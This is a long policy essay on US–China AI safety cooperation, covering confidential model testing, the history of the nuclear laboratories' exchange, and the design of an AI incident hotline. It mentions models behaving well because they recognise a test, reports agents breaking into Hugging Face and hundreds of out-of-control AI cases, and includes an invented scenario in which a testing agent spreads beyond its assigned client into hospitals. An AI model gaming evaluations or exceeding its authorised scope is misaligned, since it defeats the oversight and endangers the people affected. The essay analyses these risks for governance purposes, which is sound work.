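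Trask and colleagues acknowledge that it fell short of the full procedure. Removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the certificate describing the enclave's software. An American partner might accept that arrangement, but a Chinese ministry probably would not.

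Even a perfect enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. The trial used Intel and Nvidia chips, so a Chinese participant would have to trust two American manufacturers. An American participant would have the same problem with Chinese chips. The enclave also cannot show that the weights inside it belong to the model the public uses or that the questions are good. Nor can it rule out that the model is behaving well because it recognises a test. If only the total score leaves the enclave, nobody can read the transcripts to find broken tasks or cheating.

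Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, so the technology need not be slow. They had more difficulty with legal agreements and code review. However, they used a single graphics chip, and the largest models would need many linked machines, which they leave to future work.

### The weapons laboratories' exchange

American and Chinese scientists have worked together on sensitive measurements before. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes two decades of contact between the countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. Siegfried Hecker directed one of those laboratories, Los Alamos, from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchange, so he is defending his own work.

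A Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos in 1978. In 1990 China let five Americans see its nuclear test site at Lop Nur, although three of them had links to American intelligence. The State Department approved a formal programme in 1994, and officials from six parts of the government supervised it. The scientists worked on subjects such as protecting nuclear materials, verifying agreements and controlling exports. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and track nuclear material.

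That year a US House committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. It then began investigating the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. In 1999 the committee reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. China broke off contact with the American laboratories. Washington was also strongly discouraging contact, and the weapons scientists never resumed their exchange.

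Cox thought Americans had been helping a country that was stealing from them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Spying by China Ongoing in U.S., Panel Chief Says*, he called the thefts "a very deliberate pattern of action". The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* summarises his committee's finding that American information had helped China modernise its nuclear weapons faster. China denied any theft and, according to the Arms Control Association, argued that plenty of information was available from open sources.

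Defenders of the exchange thought the committee was wrong to blame it. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* says that elaborate controls were in place from the start, and calls the programme's suspension a setback for arms control. According to Hecker, a detailed critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, published at Stanford University, found that the committee had got some important facts wrong and drawn several unwarranted conclusions. The exchange had also benefited the United States. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels at China's test site later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

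In 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the Director of Central Intelligence that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it advised against giving up scientific contacts.

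The Jeremiah panel's account is the most convincing because the panel accepted that the theft happened without assuming that the exchange caused it. The informant came forward a year before the first workshop, so the formal programme can hardly have caused that loss, although earlier visits might have contributed. Nobody has proved that the information came from Los Alamos.

Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004. A Chinese general wanted Washington to state in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The official responsible for the American laboratories could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics it improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered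 by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the laboratory exchanges with less sensitive work, but the exchanges had still not recovered by 2026.

A spying scandal could end an exchange on AI testing in the same way, even if the spies were not involved in the exchange. A written record of what each side shared and gained would give later officials evidence to show a sceptical congressional committee, though it would not prevent the scandal.

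### What the two sides accuse each other of

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, and that China called the accusation groundless. A tester who puts thousands of hard questions to a closed model and saves the answers is doing much the same as someone who wants to copy it, so an American company would have reason to limit a Chinese laboratory's access.

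China's main complaint is that the United States is trying to hold it back. In November the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence. Washington calls this reducing risk, but to Beijing it can look as though the country proposing common safety tests is also deciding how much computing power Chinese testers may have.

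American officials also warn about Chinese open-weight models. Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and CAISI has found weak safeguards in several it tested. But the warnings suit American companies that sell closed models. Hugging Face also used a Chinese open model to defend itself.

China has objected to exclusive groupings since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative opposed forming them to obstruct other countries' AI development. The main network of AI safety institutes leaves China out, although China's own organisation has no major Western member. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, but he expected some cooperation where the two countries' interests overlap.

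### Would sharing help the rival more?

An American official could make a good case for refusing all cooperation. The United States is ahead, and skill in testing is part of its lead, since a laboratory that learns to get more out of a model in a test can also get more out of it in use. Hecker's history unexpectedly supports this argument. He thinks Chinese visitors were less interested in particular weapons secrets than in how American laboratories worked, and China later built a modern weapons laboratory along similar lines. Protecting classified documents would not have stopped them from learning that. The United States can also already test China's open-weight models on its own, so by cooperating it might give away expertise and get little in return.

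The argument applies to elicitation and dangerous test questions, but much less to reporting rules. The United States and its partners have already published their guide to testing, including its general advice on elicitation. If Chinese laboratories followed the guide's reporting rules, American officials could interpret Chinese results more easily, and Beijing would learn nothing it can't already read. Washington can also test Chinese models on its own only as long as Chinese companies keep releasing their weights.

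Refusing to cooperate also has drawbacks. After 1999 China modernised its nuclear weapons anyway and kept working with Russian weapons laboratories, while the United States lost one of its few sources of information about the programme. Hecker takes this as evidence that isolation failed, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests, because nobody knows how much faster China would have advanced with American help.

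Results on dangerous abilities are the hardest to classify as safe or unsafe to share. A rival given only a score could learn that a new model can attack power stations, but not how, and would have no way to check the result. The test transcripts would let the rival check it, but they might also contain a working attack.

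## What would make a US–China AI incident channel work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Using it does not require them to share test questions or scores. By early December neither country had announced that the channel was working, published a list of events to report, or said who would answer. Several earlier US–China lines failed because nobody with authority answered, so the choice of staff probably matters more than the equipment.

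### From Geneva to Washington

Fudan University traces the official AI talks to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco. Their officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese about American technology restrictions, and each side published its own summary. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the session as "setting up the table", with no concrete results. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the stalled Geneva talks as a reason to send technical experts alongside senior officials.

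That November, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement created no way to check compliance and no channel for warnings. Officials then held no AI talks for about two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

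Unofficial contacts continued. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes a November 2025 meeting in Dubai where more than 30 experts and former officials worked on a scheme for grading AI risks. They discussed specific scenarios and tried to understand what each side meant by "loss of control". An official channel will also need a shared vocabulary for these risks.

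Presidents Trump and Xi revived the official talks in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments (The Standard).

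The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations between Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sing Tao Daily reports that he also wanted the two countries to agree on major risks such as runaway AI agents.

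Xi was in Washington later that week, and each government published its own account of the summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) used Trump's new term, "super intelligence" or "SI", for both the dialogue and the incident channel, while China's State Council kept to "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American text as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text as promising it "in November".

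The two governments probably mean the same thing despite using different names, because the White House uses "superintelligence" for all AI. But researchers normally use the term for AI that far exceeds human ability, so an official who read "SI incident" literally might report almost nothing. An agreed threshold for warnings would therefore need one definition that works in both languages.

Some people in China link the agreement to a near miss. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu retells a CNN story of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst rejected the report. The commentary notes that the New York talks began two days after the story appeared.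 The timing is weak evidence of a connection, since Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue in May and neither government has linked the two events.

### Did the November session take place?

China seems to have wanted the November session to deal with details. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet linked to Chinese state media, cites a person involved in the negotiations and lists what the two sides could settle: how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. American officials have published nothing as specific.

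In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts. According to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the two countries were still establishing the channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

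Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should coordinate more closely against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said on American television the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. According to AsiaOne's report of the interview, he did not mention a session of the dialogue or the channel.

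On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. They may have met quietly, or may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. I think a separate session of experts is unlikely to have taken place, because the two governments did report a similar meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) records that China's commerce ministry announced on the day of the summit that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November.

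Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. No public agenda for that meeting lists the AI channel. The two leaders still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Because the AI talks began inside the trade negotiations, a dispute over tariffs could easily delay them.

### How earlier US–China lines performed

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government called it an accident, but many in China never believed that. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call until a week later.

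On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. The US ambassador waited about twelve hours for a meeting with a senior Chinese official. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days and released them after the US government said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

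The defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had acted irresponsibly and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, while the United States said it was for spying.

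Regular military talks were already faltering. China had cancelled several after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China also objected to US sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became its defence minister in March 2023. The two militaries resumed high-level contact that December, after Biden and Xi met near San Francisco.

American officials often attribute the unanswered calls to how China makes decisions. An officer who receives a call in a crisis may have no authority to discuss the crisis until the leadership has agreed on a position. Many in Washington also think Beijing cuts off contact as a punishment because it knows the Americans value contact.

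Many Chinese officials and scholars say American ships and aircraft create the danger by operating so close to China. They object that a hotline would make it safer for the Americans to continue, like giving a speeding driver a better seat belt. They also regard suspending talks as a proportionate response to an American provocation, such as an arms sale to Taiwan.

Both explanations are plausible. If the first is right, the leaders should authorise the people on duty in advance to acknowledge a message and exchange facts. If the second is right, China may answer more readily when neither government caused the danger on purpose. An escaped AI agent is closer to that case than a spy plane is, unless Beijing believes Washington sent it.

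Planned notices have sometimes worked better than crisis calls. In September 2024 China told the United States in advance that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. Cooperation on computer crime has gone less well. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to create a hotline to resolve problems with requests for investigative help, but the accompanying ministerial talks lapsed after 2017.

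At the September 2026 summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This could help if an AI error caused military forces to move, as in the case of the cargo ship. But the officers on a military line would probably know little about how to stop a company's AI agent.

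### Who would notice first?

In most AI incidents, a company would have the first useful information. The developer can see what its agent is doing and can usually cut off a closed model. The attacked organisation sees strange logins or broken software, and the cloud provider may see a sudden rise in computing use. Governments generally depend on all three for this information. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, another private company.

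Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel seemed well within reach, but that the plan lacked any role for the private sector. Without one, Washington and Beijing could have a perfect connection and nothing to send over it. Domestic reporting rules partly fill the gap:

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm, injuries after a loss of control or theft of model weights, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury |
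| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models that the EU considers a systemic risk | Serious harm, major disruption and serious security breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Organisations that run networks in China | Cyber incidents above a set level of severity, with or without AI | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies and 4 for most others |
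| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody is obliged to | Any AI incident, using up to 29 fields | None |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers send their reports to California's emergency services office, which may pass them to the federal government. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, would qualify only on other grounds, for example if the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

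The EU's law requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply sets specific deadlines in days. An American developer that follows the code might have to report an attack on a power grid to the EU within two days, long before it had to report it to California.

China's measures, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting. The attacked organisation reports the incident, and if it doesn't yet know the cause, it submits what it has and adds the rest later. The measures don't clearly cover a Chinese laboratory whose agent is damaging somebody else's network abroad.

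As a result, one government would probably learn about an incident from the victim and the other from the AI's developer. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials could hear from the hospital within hours, while the American developer might have days to report. If a Chinese agent attacked an American hospital, each government might be waiting for a report that nobody was obliged to make quickly. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make American operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that is too slow for an attack in progress.

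None of these rules requires anyone to tell a rival government. The OECD framework comes closest to a shared form, with fields for the harm, the AI system and the people affected. China is not an OECD member but could still use the form. An official could not fill in 29 fields during an attack, so the framework would suit the written report a month later better than the first warning.

### What the two sides would have to settle

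#### A threshold for warnings

Huxiu's commentary reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, about ten a day. A channel that carried them all would make the few that matter easy to miss. But if each government decides for itself what is "serious", as under the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, an embarrassed official can keep quiet. The commentary describes who should set the threshold as the main unsettled question, and says China insists that neither side should define it alone.

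A short list of observable events would leave less room for argument than a general word like "serious". I would start with four:

- An AI system is operating without permission on a network in the other country.
- Its operator cannot stop it, and it could spread across the border.
- Someone has stolen the weights of a closed model that can carry out serious cyberattacks.
- An AI error has caused armed forces to move towards the other side's forces, ships or territory.

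The cargo ship would meet the last condition even though nobody boarded it. The duty to warn should begin when an official reasonably suspects such an event, because proof could take weeks.

#### The people on duty

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, incident classes and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He added that the two sides don't need strategic trust before setting these up. The contacts would need to be reachable day and night, because evening in Washington is morning in Beijing.

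Bessent has led the talks for Washington, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to running a desk that is staffed around the clock. The State Department's risk reduction centre already handles notices at all hours, and American cyber officials know the companies. China has a national computer emergency response team, but according to Huxiu's commentary, Beijing had not said who would take the calls. Whichever offices the two governments choose, each desk needs phone numbers for people at the main laboratories who can switch off a model outside working hours.

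#### The first message

The first message about an incident should fit on one page. The sender would report what happened and when, which company and model are involved, which networks are affected, whether the system is still running, and what the company has done to stop it. The sender would also include technical details that defenders can use, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, mark each statement as confirmed or suspected, and give a time for the next update.

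An incident channel would work better with written messages than with calls, partly because AI can now imitate a voice convincingly. Each desk could sign its messages with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Officials would exchange the public keys in person. A valid signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the message is true.

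#### Answers, drills and blame

The failures of 1999, 2001 and 2023 all support a strict rule on acknowledgement. The officer at the receiving desk should confirm within perhaps 15 minutes that a person has read the message. Confirming would not mean accepting the sender's account, so the officer should not need permission to do it. If no answer came, the sender would try a second contact agreed in advance, such as the embassy.

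After a warning, the two sides could also hold a technical call within three days and exchange a written report within a month, using the OECD's fields. Yuyuan Tantian's list includes consequences for failing to report, but one rival can hardly fine another. A yearly meeting to review missed and late warnings, like the US and Soviet navies' reviews, seems more realistic.

Both desks should also test the line daily and run an unannounced exercise every few months, sometimes at weekends. The exercises should involve laboratories, since the slowest step may be finding the engineer who can stop the agent.

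Finally, people will hide accidents if a warning automatically brings punishment. China's measures allow leniency for an organisation that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly, and California exempts SB 53 reports from public records requests. The two governments could similarly agree that a warning is not an admission of fault and that neither will publish it or use it to justify sanctions. But this protection must be limited, so that a hospital that has lost its records can still sue the developer using its own evidence.

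### Twelve hours with a runaway agent

In this invented case, a California laboratory has told its agent to test one client's defences. The channel is working and both desks have staff.

| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is 6 p.m. on Friday in California. The agent finds a software supplier's password and uses it to enter the supplier's other customers. | It is 10 a.m. on Saturday. The agent enters two hospitals and a power company in Guangdong. |
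| 2 | Nobody at the laboratory has noticed. | A hospital's booking system fails, and its staff trace the traffic to a rented server in Singapore. |
| 3 | The US desk receives a question from Beijing and acknowledges it within ten minutes. | The hospital has reported the attack. The Chinese desk sends Washington the server's address and asks what it knows. |
| 4 | The desk telephones the main laboratories. One recognises the address and cuts off its model. Programs that the agent planted keep running. | Technicians disconnect the hospital's damaged system. Security officials discuss whether this is an American attack. |
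| 5 | The desk sends a first notice with the company's name, the cut-off time and ways to identify the planted programs. | The desk acknowledges the notice and passes the technical details to hospitals. |
| 7 | The laboratory is still reading its logs. | Defenders find the same programs at the power company, which the notice did not mention, and ask why. |
| 8 | The laboratory confirms the omission and finds another victim. The desk sends a correction. | The power company removes the programs before they interrupt the supply. |
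| 12 | Officials arrange a technical call for Monday. | Network records show that new commands stopped at the time Washington gave. |

China sends the first message even though the agent is American. A channel designed only for warnings from the responsible country would have carried no messages for the first few hours, and perhaps none until Monday. The desks therefore need a standard question as well as a standard warning.

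The most dangerous moment comes at hour 7, when the power company's absence from the first notice's list of victims looks like concealment. The company is missing only because the laboratory has not finished reading its logs. Its absence would have been less alarming if the list had been marked as incomplete.

The Chinese officials can also see for themselves that the commands stopped when the Americans said they had cut off the model. This shows that the notice was accurate on an important point, though it doesn't prove that the attack was an accident.

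The case would be much harder if criminals were running a Chinese open-weight model on servers in a third country and using it to attack an American hospital. The Chinese developer could not shut the model down, so Beijing could only help identify it and find the attackers. The third country's police would have to stop the servers, and neither desk can give them orders.

The agent might instead belong to an intelligence agency. If nobody had told the desk, the American officer could honestly write that no government operation was under way and be wrong. A careful officer would list in the notice which agencies they had asked, but the notice could still be false. China would have the same problem with its own agencies.

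### Were the cryptography findings an incident?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

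Other governments also heard about the discovery early. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after an American briefing, that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. There is no public account of Washington warning Beijing.

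The findings do not count as an AI incident under the definition used here. The models were in a laboratory, doing what researchers had asked. They did not cause or nearly cause serious harm, and they did not escape anyone's control. The findings would not meet any of the four suggested triggers either.

The OECD's term "hazard" is more suitable than "incident". In an incident, an AI system has led to harm, while in a hazard it could plausibly do so. A method for breaking widely used encryption is clearly a hazard, and it could do more harm than most incidents. Chinese banks and hospitals may well use some of the affected algorithms.

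That doesn't mean a channel should have carried the details. A full warning would have told China where to look, and its intelligence agencies might have used the weaknesses before other countries had replaced the algorithms. American agencies would also have lost a possible advantage. China would be tempted to withhold warnings too, since its 2021 rules require technology suppliers to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days. Each state therefore hears first about many flaws it could use for spying.

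A limited notice would have been more reasonable. Washington could have told Beijing shortly before the announcement that AI systems had found weaknesses in some current cryptography, that it saw no immediate threat, and that China should speed up its own move to quantum-resistant methods. Almost all of this became public within days, so the notice would have given away little. Although Chinese officials could not have checked the reassurance, it might also have calmed those who had read the security agency's urgent advice and wondered whether Washington could already read their messages.

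I would put hazards in a separate, voluntary category. If the two governments made reporting them compulsory, they would have to argue about every dangerous ability a laboratory discovered, and the channel might never open. The findings also matter to the desks themselves because digital signatures depend on cryptography. The channel therefore needs a way to replace its algorithms quickly and a backup, such as sealed codes exchanged by hand.

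### Could a warning do more harm than good?

Some American officials will object that a warning exposes weakness. China would learn from it that a leading American laboratory has lost control of its system, which safeguards failed, and perhaps which software flaw the agent used. Chinese officials have the same reason to keep quiet about incidents at their own laboratories, especially after Washington has called Chinese models dangerous.

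The objection that a warning gives information to a rival is weaker once the agent is inside the rival's network. The victim already has the broken machines and the attack traffic, and will probably work out much of the rest. A warning then mainly helps the victim understand the intention behind the attack and stop it sooner. But if an agent escapes its sandbox in California and goes no further, a warning gives China new information and protects nobody there. This is a good reason to limit compulsory warnings to events that cross the border or soon could. The drawback is that each country would not hear about many near misses that its own laboratories could learn from.

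The other serious objection is that the receiver may not believe the warning, since a state that launched a cyberattack deliberately could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. But a warning might still change minds. As a hypothetical example, suppose Chinese officials think an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. They expect Washington to send a prompt warning after 60% of accidents and a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks. A warning is then three times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate attack, so receiving one should raise the probability they assign to an accident from 50% to 75%, and receiving none should lower it to 33%.

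A warning that the receiver can check is stronger evidence of an accident. Suppose Washington also gives a method that stops the attack, and that it would do so after 50% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, because sharing the method would mean giving up a deliberate operation. The chance that the incident was an accident then rises to about 91%.

The result depends heavily on what officials believed beforehand. If they are already 90% sure that the attack is deliberate, as they might be during a crisis over Taiwan, the simple warning leaves them 75% sure, and even the method that works leaves them 47% sure. A channel would therefore be least effective in a crisis, when the two countries need it most. Regular, accurate messages about smaller incidents could lower these percentages.
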